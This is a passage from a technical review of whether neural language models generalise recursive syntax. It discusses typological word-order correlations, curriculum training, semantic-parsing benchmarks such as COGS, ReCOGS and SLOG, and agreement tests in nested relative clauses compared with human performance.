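The verb-type pairs are harder to interpret because they mix two kinds of sentence. In a simple sentence with a marked object, the network only has to link the verb to a noun that is present. In a relative clause, it has to recognise that the object is missing because the filler came earlier. El-Naggar and colleagues report one accuracy for both, so a network could get every simple sentence right and guess on the relative clauses. The scores also varied between languages, with standard deviations of 9.6 to 15.5 percentage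 points. Reporting each construction separately would make this a much better test of filler-gap dependencies.

*Anything Goes?* (2025), a study of word order inside noun phrases, also reports that perplexity and a more specific test disagreed. The perplexity of GPT-2 small, an early transformer language model, did not distinguish word orders found in real languages from those found in none, but the model's performance on a generalisation test did.

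### Typological alignment

Typological alignment is the correlation between a model's perplexity on each language and how common that language's word order is worldwide. A correlation of −1 would mean that perplexity fell linearly as word orders became more common, and 0 would mean that there was no linear relationship. El-Naggar and colleagues took the comparison from *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Ueda and colleagues, 2024), which found that models with human-like limits, such as limited memory, tended to have lower perplexity on common word orders.

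El-Naggar estimates that 54 per cent of languages use subject-object-verb order, as Japanese does, 23 per cent use subject-verb-object order, as English does, and only 1 per cent use object-verb-subject order. The paper reports correlations multiplied by 100, but the table gives them on the usual scale of −1 to 1.

| Network | 3–8 words | 9–10 words | 11–20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
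| LSTM | −0.14 | −0.31 | −0.33 |
| Transformer | −0.28 | −0.10 | −0.19 |

With 96 languages, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 in either direction to be significant at the 5 per cent level. On the long set, the two recurrent networks clearly did better on common word orders, but the transformer's correlation was just too weak to be significant. El-Naggar and colleagues conclude that models tend to generalise to longer sentences more easily when the word order is common. They attribute the simple recurrent network's strong result to its limited working memory, since it has neither the gates of an LSTM nor attention.

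The simple recurrent network's result comes largely from the switch that sets the order of subject and verb. On the long set, its average perplexity was between 91.8 and 94.6 for the three basic orders with the subject before the verb, and between 109.0 and 118.0 for the three with the verb first. About four fifths of the world's languages put the subject before the verb. But only 4 per cent use the order object, subject, verb, and the network handled it almost as well as the most common order.

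Memory is a plausible explanation for the difference between the networks, but the simple recurrent network was also about 70 times smaller than the LSTM. A small LSTM might show the same preference. The languages may also differ in how predictable their sentences are under the true grammar, because some word orders allow more ways of joining clauses with *and*. Subtracting the lower bound for each language would remove this difference.

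The amount of training matters too. In their earlier study of the same kind of language, El-Naggar and colleagues measured alignment during training, using test sentences of familiar length. After five passes through the data, the correlation was 0.40 for the LSTM and 0.25 for the transformer, meaning both did worse on common word orders. By the end of training, the figures were 0.05 and −0.33. Because the transformer's correlation changed sign during training, it is hard to treat such a preference as a fixed property of a type of network.

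### Relative clauses inside other clauses

Two further test sets target unbounded dependencies, with 500 sentences each per language. In the RECURSIVE set, one relative clause contains another. In the EMBEDDED set, a relative clause reaches into a complement clause. In the English-like language, the sentences follow these patterns:

- RECURSIVE: *fruits ga which pasta ga which John ga promised nibbles received wall o*
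- EMBEDDED: *fruits ga which John ga said that pasta ga nibbles received wall o*

The first means that John promised the pasta, the pasta nibbles the fruits, and the fruits received the wall. In the second, John said that the pasta nibbles the fruits. Both sentences have thirteen words and depth 2, a length and a depth that are new to the networks. They also have a transitive main verb after a relative clause, which never occurred in training and could itself cause errors. Replacing *received wall o* with *walk* would remove this problem and shorten the sentence to eleven words, but length and depth would still increase together, unlike in the design of Lakretz and colleagues.

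El-Naggar and colleagues report only the typological alignment for these sets.

| Network | RECURSIVE | EMBEDDED |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.13 | −0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| Transformer | −0.05 | −0.24 |

None of the RECURSIVE correlations is significant. El-Naggar and colleagues suggest that "possibly LMs simply failed to learn such a complex structure". They mark two of the EMBEDDED correlations as significant, those for the transformer and the simple recurrent network, although a correlation of −0.18 falls slightly short of significance in the standard two-sided test with 96 languages.

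Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the perplexities or any accuracy for the two sets. The correlations can't replace them, because multiplying every perplexity by 100 would leave a correlation unchanged. A network could have a correlation near zero whether it predicted nested relative clauses well in every language or failed in every language. The results therefore don't show whether any of the networks failed on the RECURSIVE set, or whether the transformer, which had a correlation of −0.24 on the EMBEDDED set, succeeded there.

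There is another difficulty with combining the languages. The RECURSIVE sentences are centre-embedded in English order but not in every other order. In the Japanese-like language, the relative clause comes before its noun:

- *John ga promised which pasta ga nibbles which fruits ga wall o received*

Each relative clause is complete before the next one begins, so a network never has to track more than one subject whose verb is still to come. The table shows the most subject-verb pairs that are incomplete at once in the three languages for which El-Naggar and colleagues give examples.

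| Language | RECURSIVE | EMBEDDED |
|---|---|---|
| English-like | 3 | 2 |
| Japanese-like | 1 | 2 |
| Verb first, subject last | 1 | 2 |

In two of the three languages, then, the sentences meant to test recursion require less memory than the others. The switches make a relative clause separate a subject from its verb in exactly 48 of the 96 languages. In these, either the subject comes before the verb and the clause follows the noun, or the verb comes before the subject and the clause precedes the noun. English and Japanese both have common word orders, but English is in this half and Japanese is not. A network that did very badly on centre embedding could therefore still have a correlation near zero on the RECURSIVE set.

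Comparing the same trained networks' accuracy on the two kinds of sentence could give a much clearer answer. In the English-like language, both kinds have the same length and depth, and the same distance between the main verb and its subject. They differ mainly in how many subjects have yet to be matched with a verb, so the comparison would come close to isolating the effect of centre embedding. Comparing the 48 languages where the RECURSIVE sentences are centre-embedded with the 48 where they are not would then show whether the difference holds across word orders.

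### Short sentences first

In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (April 2026) tested whether the order of training matters, a question that goes back to Elman's claim about starting small. They trained the same networks on the same languages in six stages, from three-word sentences to eight-word ones. Each stage also included 5 per cent from each earlier length, to stop the networks from forgetting shorter sentences. The total was again 80,000 sentences.

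The table compares average perplexity over the 96 languages in random order and in stages.

| Network | Training order | 3–8 words | 9–10 words | 11–20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | Random | 40.3 | 68.4 | 103.5 |
| | Short first | 45.5 | 83.5 | 112.0 |
| LSTM | Random | 38.7 | 92.3 | 171.3 |
| | Short first | 44.4 | 108.3 | 137.4 |
| Transformer | Random | 42.4 | 65.0 | 101.5 |
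| | Short first | 51.3 | 64.1 | 97.2 |

The LSTM improved considerably on the longest sentences, and the transformer improved slightly on both longer sets. The simple recurrent network got worse at every length. El-Naggar and colleagues describe the staged results on longer sentences as comparable or better, but their figures don't support this for the medium set, where both recurrent networks did worse in all six basic word orders.

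All three networks also did worse on sentences of familiar length. One likely reason is that eight-word sentences made up three quarters of the last stage but only a sixth of the short test set, so the networks may have learned to assign long sentences a higher probability. This would also help on the long set, so the LSTM's improvement there could come from predicting length better rather than from learning the grammar better.

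The minimal pairs support this reading. Accuracy fell for every network on both types of pair.

| Network | Case markers, random | Case markers, short first | Verb type, random | Verb type, short first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 97.4% | 92.6% | 77.4% | 63.0% |
| LSTM | 97.2% | 95.6% | 85.1% | 78.1% |
| Transformer | 97.7% | 96.3% | 81.0% | 74.4% |

With staged training, the transformer's perplexity on the medium set improved slightly, but its verb-type accuracy on pairs from the same set fell by almost seven points. Perplexity alone would therefore be a misleading measure of whether the training helped the model generalise.

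These results are evidence against ordering sentences by length, but they don't show much about the effect of introducing nested clauses gradually. A nested clause needs at least seven words, so the first four stages contained none, and the networks had only two stages in which to learn them. As a next step, El-Naggar and colleagues suggest ordering the sentences by the complexity of their constructions, which would be closer to Elman's stages. For the RECURSIVE set, they again report only correlations, none significant, so the effect of staged training on nested relative clauses remains unknown.

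## Translating longer sentences into logical forms

The perplexities in El-Naggar's experiments were hard to interpret because a model can predict the next word poorly for many reasons. Researchers can instead train a model in semantic parsing, the task of translating a sentence into a logical form, which is a formula that states who did what to whom. They then check whether the model still gets the meaning right when sentences are longer or more deeply nested than any in training.

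A network can't produce the right formula just by counting nouns and verbs, and a single formula tests every noun and verb in the sentence. However, the model has to learn an artificial notation as well as the grammar, and the formulas are very long. Much of the debate over these tests is about whether low scores come from the grammar or the notation.

### One sentence and its formula

Most of the tests use the notation of COGS, a dataset that Kim and Linzen (2020) introduced in *COGS*. It numbers the words of a sentence from 0 and gives each noun or verb a variable with that number. In *The cat that the dog chased meowed*, x₁ is the cat, x₄ the dog, x₅ the chasing and x₆ the meowing. The formula joins six statements:

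| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| \*cat(x₁) | x₁ is the cat (the asterisk stands for *the*) |
| \*dog(x₄) | x₄ is the dog |
| cat.nmod(x₁, x₅) | the clause about chasing modifies *cat* |
| chase.agent(x₅, x₄) | the dog did the chasing |
| chase.theme(x₅, x₁) | the cat is what the dog chased |
| meow.agent(x₆, x₁) | the cat did the meowing |

No noun follows *chased*, but the fifth statement gives the verb's object, so a model must link the filler to its gap to write this formula.

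Adding *that the boy saw* after *dog* adds four statements: \*boy(x₇), dog.nmod(x₄, x₈), see.agent(x₈, x₇) and see.theme(x₈, x₄). It also moves *chased* and *meowed* later in the sentence, so their variables become x₉ and x₁₀ everywhere. A variable counts as three symbols (the x, an underscore and the number), and every bracket, comma and dot counts as one. The four extra words therefore add 47 symbols to the output.

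### Near-zero scores on COGS

Kim and Linzen generated English sentences and their formulas from a grammar. The training set has 24,155 examples, and the test set has 1,000 examples of each of 21 kinds of novelty. Eighteen kinds are lexical, meaning that a familiar word appears in a new role. For instance, *hedgehog* is only ever a subject in training and becomes an object in the test. The other three are structural, and two of these test recursion:

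- complement clauses, as in *Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced*
- prepositional phrases, as in *Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table*

Both examples have depth 2, counting nested clauses in one and nested phrases in the other. Training sentences have a depth of at most 2, and test sentences have depths of 3 to 12. Both constructions are right-branching, and COGS has no relative clauses.

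A transformer and two kinds of LSTM, all trained from scratch, correctly translated 96 to 99 per cent of new sentences that resembled the training sentences. Across the 21 new kinds of sentence, they averaged between 16 and 35 per cent. They scored almost nothing on the two recursion tests, where the best model, an ordinary LSTM, got 3 per cent right at depths 3 to 5 and none beyond. Kim and Linzen cite a 1974 study in which people understood three to five levels of right-branching complement clauses, so human limits don't excuse the models' failure.

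However, the errors suggest that length was the problem. In 90.3 per cent of them, the model ended the formula too early. The few correct answers were all for prepositional phrases at depth 3 and had at most 120 symbols, while the longest formula in training had 153. The transformer also had trouble with long formulas at familiar depths. On ordinary test sentences whose formulas exceeded 95 symbols, it got only 13 per cent right, compared with 68 per cent for the LSTM. A model that fails on long formulas within its training range will fail on the recursion tests whatever it has learned about clauses.

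### Is structure the difficulty?

Later sequence models did much better on COGS overall, but hardly any better on recursion. Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, trained BART and T5, two transformers that had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text, and compared them with parsers that have some grammatical structure built in. BART and T5 are sequence-to-sequence models, which read one sequence and write another. The table gives the percentage of formulas that were exactly right.

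| Model | Complement clauses | Prepositional phrases | Phrase moved to subject | 18 lexical kinds | All 21 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0 | 12 | 0 | 91 | 79 |
| T5 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 97 | 83 |
| AM-Parser | 100 | 99 | 78 | 100 | 98 |
| LeAR | 100 | 99 | 93 | 99 | 99 |

T5's overall score of 83 per cent looks respectable only because lexical tests make up six sevenths of the total.

Yao and Koller conclude that sequence-to-sequence models have a specific weakness with new structures, in addition to their known weakness with length. Their main evidence is a test in which prepositional phrases modify the subject, as in *The cake on the table burned*. In the training data, these phrases modify only objects, as in *Noah ate the cake on the plate*. The test sentences are no longer than the training sentences, but BART and T5 got none of them right.

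Yao and Koller also replaced the formulas with simpler outputs to test whether the notation caused the errors. When T5 had to write a syntax tree, it scored 7 per cent on complement clauses and 9 per cent on prepositional phrases. When it only had to label each word with a part of speech, such as noun or verb, it scored 4 per cent on both. Yao and Koller take this as a sign that the difficulty is general. But labelling words requires no recursion, and a baseline that gave each word its most frequent label scored 98 and 100 per cent. They class this baseline as structure-aware, although the only structural rule it follows is that every word gets exactly one label. That rule ensures that its output is the right length, so T5's low labelling scores seem to me to be further trouble with length. Yao and Koller also report that the main error on the recursion tests was an output that was not long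 or deep enough.

In another variant, the model answered a question by copying words from the sentence. For example, it was given *Ava said that Emma liked that Noah noticed that a dog ran* and asked *What did Ava say?* T5 scored 95 per cent on complement clauses and 97 per cent on prepositional phrases. This doesn't show that it understood the nesting, because the answer is everything after *said*.

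A harder set of questions includes relative clauses. In *Noah ate the cakes beside a plate that was cooked*, the singular *was* shows that the relative clause modifies *plate*. With *were*, it would modify *cakes*. Yao and Koller trained the models on three of the four combinations of singular and plural and tested them on the fourth. T5 scored 22 per cent and BART 14 per cent. Underdetermination might explain these scores, because a model can fit any three of the combinations with a rule that gives the wrong answer for the fourth. Length can't explain them, since the training and test sentences are about equally long.

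### Joining sentences to add length without depth

Wu and colleagues blame the notation for much of the failure. COGS numbers its variables by position, so a longer sentence needs higher numbers. If the highest variable in the training set is x₄₇, a model trained from scratch still has its random starting representation of 48. A transformer's encodings for the later positions have the same problem. Deeper sentences in COGS are always longer, so a model could fail on all of them for this reason alone.

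Their remedy is to join existing training examples end to end. The variables of the added sentence continue the numbering, and its formula follows the first one. For example:

- *Mia ate a cake* and *Noah knew that the cat painted* become one input of ten words.
- In the joined formula, the painting changes from x₅ to x₉.

The model now trains on long inputs, long formulas and high variable numbers, but no sentence is nested more deeply than before. When Wu and colleagues added between 256 and 3,072 joined examples, both an LSTM and a transformer improved greatly on the two recursion tests. They scored far higher than the best published sequence-to-sequence model, which had reached 25 per cent on complement clauses and 35 per cent on prepositional phrases. The parsers with built-in structure were already close to 100 per cent, and neither model surpassed them.

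This is strong evidence that unfamiliar length caused most of the original failure. If the models had been unable to apply the rule beyond depth 2, joining shallow sentences could not have helped so much. But chains of complement clauses are an easy kind of recursion. Each statement in the formula links words that are close together, so a model can translate the chain piece by piece, much as it would translate a series of separate sentences. Wu and colleagues didn't test centre embedding, which requires more memory, so their result doesn't show whether joining sentences would help there.

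T5 encodes the distance between words instead of their absolute positions, so untrained positions should not affect it in the same way. Wu and colleagues write that it nevertheless "remains 0.0% on both splits", but their table of earlier results gives 0% for complement clauses and 9% for prepositional phrases, which matches the table's source, Yao and Koller. These low scores show that relative positions don't solve the problem by themselves, but T5 might still succeed after training on joined sentences, because Yao and Koller trained it on the original COGS data.

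Phrases modifying the subject needed other changes. Wu and colleagues point out that a learner who sees only modified objects could reasonably conclude that subjects can't have modifiers. The variable numbering strengthens this impression, because modifiers in the training set occur only with high variable numbers. To break the association, the researchers moved some objects to the front of the sentence (*The box in the tent Emma was lended*) and added the filler word *um* to other sentences. Accuracy rose from 0 to 8.7 per cent for the LSTM and 20.5 per cent for the transformer. Adding sentences such as *A leaf painting the spaceship froze* raised it to 88.7 and 82.7 per cent, but these sentences contain a modified subject, the structure the model was supposed to work out for itself.

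ReCOGS, the revised dataset, includes the joined sentences, the fronted objects and the filler words. It also gives variables random numbers, so x₃ might become 46 throughout a formula. The random numbers made the task harder. Both models performed significantly better when Wu and colleagues restored the position-based numbers, so the old numbering had been helping the models as well as hindering them. Kim and Linzen had chosen it to help, so that models would not have to generate arbitrary variable names.

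In 2025, William Bruns showed that a transformer can in principle do the task without building a tree. He wrote a program for the version of ReCOGS with position-based numbers in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to steps a transformer can carry out. The program matches flat patterns of word classes, has separate instructions for prepositional phrases and complement clauses, and writes the formula one symbol at a time. It scored close to 100 per cent on the structural tests. Because Bruns supplied the grammar himself, this shows that a transformer can represent a solution but doesn't show that it would learn one. The result also fits the suspicion that right-branching recursion is easy to handle, since the program does it without a tree or stack.

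### Relative clauses in SyGNS

*SyGNS* (Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui, 2021) trained a GRU and a transformer on sentences of depths 0 and 1, such as *Two dogs that all cats kicked loved Ann*. It then tested them on sentences of depths 2 to 4, such as *Two dogs that a bear that chased all polite cats kicked loved Ann*. Besides the relative clauses, the models had to translate words such as *all* and *two*. Exact-match accuracy at depth 2 was below 1 per cent in all three notations tested, including one without variables or brackets.

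In one notation, they also gave partial credit for each correct piece of a formula. In a second experiment, they added about 2,000 training sentences at every depth, using only the quantifiers *one*, *two* and *every*. The test sentences used *a*, *three* and *all* instead, which the models had seen in sentences without relative clauses. The table gives the transformer's scores as percentages.

| Depth | Trained to depth 1, exact | Trained to depth 1, partial | Trained at every depth, exact | Trained at every depth, partial |
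|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 64.6 | 54.6 | 90.5 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 46.6 | 4.5 | 70.4 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 37.6 | 1.6 | 60.3 |

The partial scores are weaker evidence of generalisation than they look, because the models mostly got the beginning of the sentence right. In the second experiment, the transformer was almost always wrong at depth 4, although it had trained on sentences of that depth and was 98.1 per cent accurate on validation sentences. Replacing *two* with *three* was enough to make it fail. Part of its failure in the first experiment may therefore come from a general difficulty in recombining familiar pieces inside long sentences, rather than from new depth.

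### Centre embedding in SLOG

Li, Donatelli and colleagues (2023), in *SLOG*, extended COGS to 17 structural tests, several of them with relative clauses. Two use centre embedding, in sentences of this pattern:

- Depth 2: *Eva saw the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased*
- Depth 3: *Ava held the cake that the boy that the girl that Liam saw liked ate*

The outermost relative clause modifies the object, so the main clause is already complete when the nesting begins. At depth 3 the reader has to remember three subjects until their verbs appear, one fewer than in the sentences about the cat that meowed.

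The training set has depths 0 to 2 and 4. One test has depth 3, and the other has depths 5 to 12. Leaving depth 3 out of training is a good idea because sentences of that depth are shorter than many training sentences, so a model that fails on them can't be failing because of length.

Li and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch and adapted T5 and LLaMA, a larger language model from Meta. The small transformer got over 99 per cent of ordinary test sentences right but none of those with centre embedding at depth 3. It had apparently learned about particular depths rather than a rule that connects them, like Sennhauser and Berwick's LSTMs, which made more errors at the even depths they had not trained on. This is the clearest failure of depth generalisation in these datasets, because neither length nor greater depth can explain it.

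Li and colleagues divided the test sentences of depths 5 to 12 by whether the correct formula was longer than 229 symbols, the maximum in training. All three transformers scored zero on every construction when the formula exceeded this length. For the remaining sentences, T5 scored 37.0 per cent on prepositional phrases, 17.7 on complement clauses and 0.0 on centre embedding. Li and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar depth and unfamiliar length both cause errors.

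For centre embedding, though, none of the deeper test sentences seems to fit within the training length. Counting symbols as before, a sentence of depth 4 with *the* before every noun has 229, which matches the reported maximum. The shortest sentence of depth 5 that follows the published pattern, with *a* in place of *the* and names wherever possible, has 251. Unless some test sentences have a different form, we can't use the zero scores to separate the effect of depth from that of length. Joining training sentences, as in ReCOGS, would fix this.

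### What counts as a correct formula

Kim and Linzen counted a formula as correct only if it matched the reference symbol for symbol. This rule, called exact match, rejects formulas that mean the same as the reference but are written differently. "The dog chased and the cat meowed" means the same as "the cat meowed and the dog chased", and the dog can be x₄ or x₉ as long as the name is the same throughout. Li and colleagues therefore sorted the statements alphabetically and renumbered the variables before comparing formulas. Wu and colleagues similarly accepted any order and any one-to-one renaming.

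On centre embedding at depth 3, T5 scored 0.0 per cent by exact match, but the same outputs scored 64.1 per cent when reordering and renaming were allowed. When Li and colleagues trained T5 on a more compact notation without variables, it scored 99.8 per cent. A tester who relied on the 0.0 per cent score alone would have wrongly reported that T5 can't handle a depth between two that it was trained on.

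In the notation without variables, *A cat slept* is sleep(agent=cat). The next table compares this notation with the COGS notation, where reordering and renaming are allowed.

| Test | T5, COGS notation | T5, no variables | LLaMA, COGS notation | LLaMA, no variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre embedding, depth 3 | 64.1% | 99.8% | 50.7% | 99.8% |
| Centre embedding, depths 5–12 | 0.0% | 7.8% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
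| Complement clauses, depths 5–12 | 5.3% | 46.2% | 12.1% | 44.1% |
| Prepositional phrases, depths 5–12 | 16.6% | 63.0% | 20.6% | 90.9% |
| Relative clause on the subject | 0.2% | 60.8% | 29.5% | 73.9% |

Wu and colleagues object that this notation leaves out part of the problem. In it, *A zebra needs to walk* becomes need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra)), which could also mean that one zebra needs another to walk. They are right about English, and Li and colleagues recommend the COGS notation for the same reason. The ambiguity matters less for these scores because no sentence in SLOG repeats a noun, so a reader can always recover the intended meaning.

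Deep centre embedding is the only test in the table where the notation made little difference. Pre-training on syntactic transformations can still improve the score. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports gains of 8 and 14 percentage points over T5. T5 and LLaMA had also been trained on a great deal of text before the experiment, so nobody can be sure which structures were new to them. Li and colleagues think very deep centre embedding may have been new, given how rare Karlsson found it to be.

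Scoring whole formulas also penalises length, whatever the notation. A centre-embedded sentence in SLOG with depth *d* typically has 3 + 4*d* statements, which is 15 at depth 3 and 51 at depth 12. If a model had a 98 per cent chance of getting each statement right, independently and at every depth, it would get 74 per cent of formulas right at depth 3 and 36 per cent at depth 12. Reporting accuracy per statement at each depth would separate this effect from a real decline in how well the model handles clauses. The effect of length can't account for scores of zero.

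### Parsers with grammar built in

The AM-Parser scored 100 per cent on centre embedding at depth 3 in SLOG and 99.5 per cent at depths 5 to 12. Its neural network gives each word a small piece of meaning with labelled slots (*chase* has one for the agent and one for the theme) and predicts a tree that shows which piece fills which slot. Fixed, hand-written rules, rather than the network, then combine the pieces into a graph. The rules work the same way at any depth, and the order of statements and the names of variables don't matter in the graph.

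The AM-Parser's design also limits what it can handle. The version that Li and colleagues used allows only trees whose branches don't cross, so it got every question like *What did Ava say that the cat saw?* wrong. A version that allows crossing got 36 per cent of these right but did worse on most other tests. The AM-Parser also scored zero on relative clauses such as *that Emma gave a cake to*, where the gap is an indirect object. Its overall score on the 17 tests was 70.8 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for T5 and LLaMA.

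Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, replaced the fixed rules with learned ones. A frozen language model first turns the words into vectors, and the system reduces each vector to one of 32 codes. A row of cells, one for each content word, then updates up to 60 times. Each cell's update depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so information about distant words has to pass from cell to cell. This network has just 81,000 trainable weights. It scored 100 per cent on centre embedding at every depth tested and 67.3 per cent overall.

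The title is accurate only for the updating step. Wei defined 24 grammatical types, of the kind used in categorial grammar, and rules for merging them. A conventional parser applied these rules to the training sentences, and the network learned to reproduce the types at the beginning and end of each parse. At test time Wei scored the types rather than a formula written by the network. A fixed program can convert correct types into the right relations for 16,987 of the 17,000 test sentences, so the scores are roughly comparable with those of the AM-Parser. But Wei's network received as labels much of what T5 had to learn from pairs of sentences and formulas.

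SLOG's training set contains relative clauses and *wh*-questions, although Wei describes it as having neither and as identical to that of COGS. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) repeats this mistake. Li and colleagues' training set has 32,755 examples, whereas the COGS set has 24,155, and the additions include relative clauses on objects, simple questions and centre embedding up to depth 4. Wei's own design is further evidence, since four of the 24 types exist only for relative clauses and questions, and the network could hardly have learned to assign them without examples. Its perfect scores therefore show generalisation from depth 4 to depth 12, which is less astonishing than parsing twelve nested relative clauses without ever having trained on one. The result is still impressive, and none of the transformers managed it.

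The mistake does affect how Wei explains the network's errors. Wei attributes the network's failure on many questions about objects to a lack of questions in its training data, but *What did Emma see?* is one of Li and colleagues' training examples. The actual cause must be narrower, perhaps the particular verbs or the combination with other modifiers.

The network parses twelve nested relative clauses when the outermost one modifies an object, but it failed on all 953 test sentences that Wei classes as having a relative clause on the main subject, such as *A cake that Liam found was investigated by the cat*. In SLOG's training set, relative clauses modify subjects only inside other relative clauses, where Wei's system gives verbs a different type. The network seems to have learned a rule that it can repeat without limit, but only in positions where relative clauses appeared in training.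 It would therefore probably fail on *The cat that the dog chased meowed*, which has seven words and a nesting depth of 1.

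## Checking verb agreement in nested clauses against human performance

Researchers have used verb agreement to compare language models with people directly because, unlike writing logical forms, it doesn't require either to learn a special notation. Any language model that predicts words assigns probabilities to *chases* and *chase*, and people can notice when a sentence contains the wrong one. In 2022, one group concluded that transformers were worse than people at sentences with a single relative clause. In 2024, Lampinen reversed the result by putting as few as two ordinary sentences before each test sentence.

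### A choice between two verb forms

The tester gives the model the start of a sentence:

- The cats that the dog near the boys …

The next word should be *chases*, because its subject is *dog*. As with other minimal pairs, the test is a forced choice: the model passes if it assigns *chases* a higher probability than *chase*, regardless of the probabilities of other words. The tester can then add *chases* and compare *meow* with *meows* in the same way.

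The sentence *The cats that the dog near the boys chases meow* has ten words and embedding depth 1. *Cats* is the outer subject and *dog* the inner subject. *Boys* is an attractor, a noun that comes between a verb and its subject and differs from the subject in number. *Near the boys* adds distance between *dog* and *chases* but no depth, because it isn't a clause. In the shorter *The cats that the dog chases meow*, a model could get the inner verb right by copying the number of the last noun. That shortcut fails in the longer sentence, where the model has to track the number of both subjects while processing a third noun.

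Each of the three nouns can be singular (S) or plural (P), which gives eight versions. The example is PSP, with the letters in the order outer subject, inner subject, third noun. It is the hardest version for most English models because three things favour the wrong verb, *chase*. The nearest noun is plural, and so is the first noun, whose own verb has not yet appeared. *Chase* is also more common than *chases*, because English uses it after *to*, *I* and *you*, and as a noun. In the SPS version, *The cat that the dogs near the boy chase*, the other two nouns still favour the wrong verb, but the correct form is the more common one.

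### Number units in an LSTM

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) worked out how an LSTM stores grammatical number and used this to predict where it would fail. Other researchers had trained the network, which has 1,300 units, on 80 million words of Italian Wikipedia. In an English network of the same kind, just two units had turned out to carry a subject's number over a long distance, one for singular and one for plural.

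To find the corresponding Italian units, they set one unit at a time to zero and tested sentences like *The boy next to the woman knows*. Removing unit 815 reduced accuracy from 94 to 75 per cent when the subject was plural and the attractor singular, and from 98 to 95 per cent in the opposite case. They repeated the experiment with 19 more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On average, removing two units reduced accuracy for plural subjects to chance. Removing more reduced it to about 10 per cent, so the networks evidently defaulted to the singular once the stored grammatical number was gone.

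Unit 815 is positive after a plural subject and negative after a singular one. Its input gate opens at the subject and then closes, so the attractor can't overwrite the stored number. Its forget gate stays close to 1 until the verb. Other units also encode number, but they switch to the number of each new noun. The network can therefore hold only one noun's number over a long distance, while also briefly storing the number of the latest noun.

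This arrangement should fail when the network has to track two subjects at once and each is some distance from its verb. The outer subject occupies the long-lasting store until its verb appears. That leaves only the short-lived store for the inner subject, and the attractor overwrites it. The network should therefore do worse on the inner verb, even though the outer verb is farther from its subject. Sentences like *The son says that the friend next to the boy knows* should cause no trouble, because *says* frees the long-lasting store before *friend* appears.

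The results matched the predictions. The network made almost no errors on the sentences with *says*. In the nested sentences, it was above chance on the outer verb, and also on the inner verb when that verb directly followed its subject. When *next to* and another noun separated the inner verb from its subject, and the two subjects differed in number, the network got the inner verb wrong more often than right, mostly giving it the number of the outer subject.

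Of the failures in these comparisons, this one is the most convincing evidence that the network lacks a rule. Length isn't the cause, because the sentences are short and the network handles a longer dependency in the same sentence. A network with a rule it could apply repeatedly would store the second grammatical number the same way as the first.

### The Italian experiment with people

Lakretz and colleagues then gave the same kinds of sentence to 61 Italian-speaking psychology students. The words appeared one at a time, every half second. Participants pressed a key when they noticed a mistake, and at the end of each sentence they judged whether it was correct. Each person saw 540 sentences over two sessions. A third had a verb with the wrong number, a third were correct, and the rest were fillers, many with other kinds of mistake. To compare participants with the network, the researchers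 counted each wrong verb that a participant missed as an error.

As with the network, people's errors increased more on the inner verb than on the outer one when the two subjects differed in number (p = 0.008 for the longer sentences). But separating the inner verb from its subject, which made the verb harder for the network, did not make it significantly harder for people. People also scored above chance on the longer inner dependency, where the network scored below chance, though Lakretz and colleagues call the human result marginal (p = 0.028).

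That is weak evidence that people have a recursive rule and the network doesn't. The researchers themselves suggest that the difference might just be in how many long dependencies each can handle. The network can handle one but fails at two, while people can handle two but might fail at three.

### Three extra words for a transformer

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, repeated the test with eight transformers. Six were English models, four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa, which uses the words on both sides of the missing verb. These six were nearly perfect on the inner verb in short sentences such as *The keys that the man holds are*. The researchers then added three words, as in *The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are*. All four GPT-2 models fell below chance on the inner verb in the PSP version,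 and both RoBERTa models did so in PSP and SPS. The GPT-2 models stayed above chance on the outer verb.

The other two transformers were Italian-language models. They did badly even on the short sentences, and Lakretz and colleagues considered them undertrained, so their results are weak evidence about nesting.

Unfamiliar length or depth cannot explain the English models' failure, because the sentences have about ten words and one relative clause, and GPT-2 trained on passages many times longer. Overloading of a single memory store is also an unlikely explanation, because a transformer keeps a record of every word and can attend to *man* directly. The models either lacked a reliable agreement rule or had one that the test did not elicit.

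### What an accuracy below 50 per cent reveals

Guessing gives the right answer half the time, so a model that is right only 8 per cent of the time must be responding to something in the sentence, or to the verb forms themselves, that points to the wrong answer. In the PSP version, a model would get every inner verb wrong if it always matched the nearest noun, always matched the first noun, or always chose the plural. Results from the other seven versions can distinguish between these explanations.

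Lampinen reports how Chinchilla, a transformer with 70 billion weights, performed on all eight versions of the English sentences from the 2022 study. The table shows the percentage of errors on the inner verb. The columns for two examples, eight examples and people are discussed below.

| Version | Chinchilla, no examples | Two examples | Eight examples | People, first encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
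| SSS | 25.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 14.5 |
| SSP | 72.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 32.7 |
| PSS | 40.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 61.8 |
| PSP | 91.8 | 19.2 | 15.8 | 53.7 |
| SPS | 14.9 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 27.3 |
| SPP | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 40.0 |
| PPS | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 20.0 |
| PPP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.9 |

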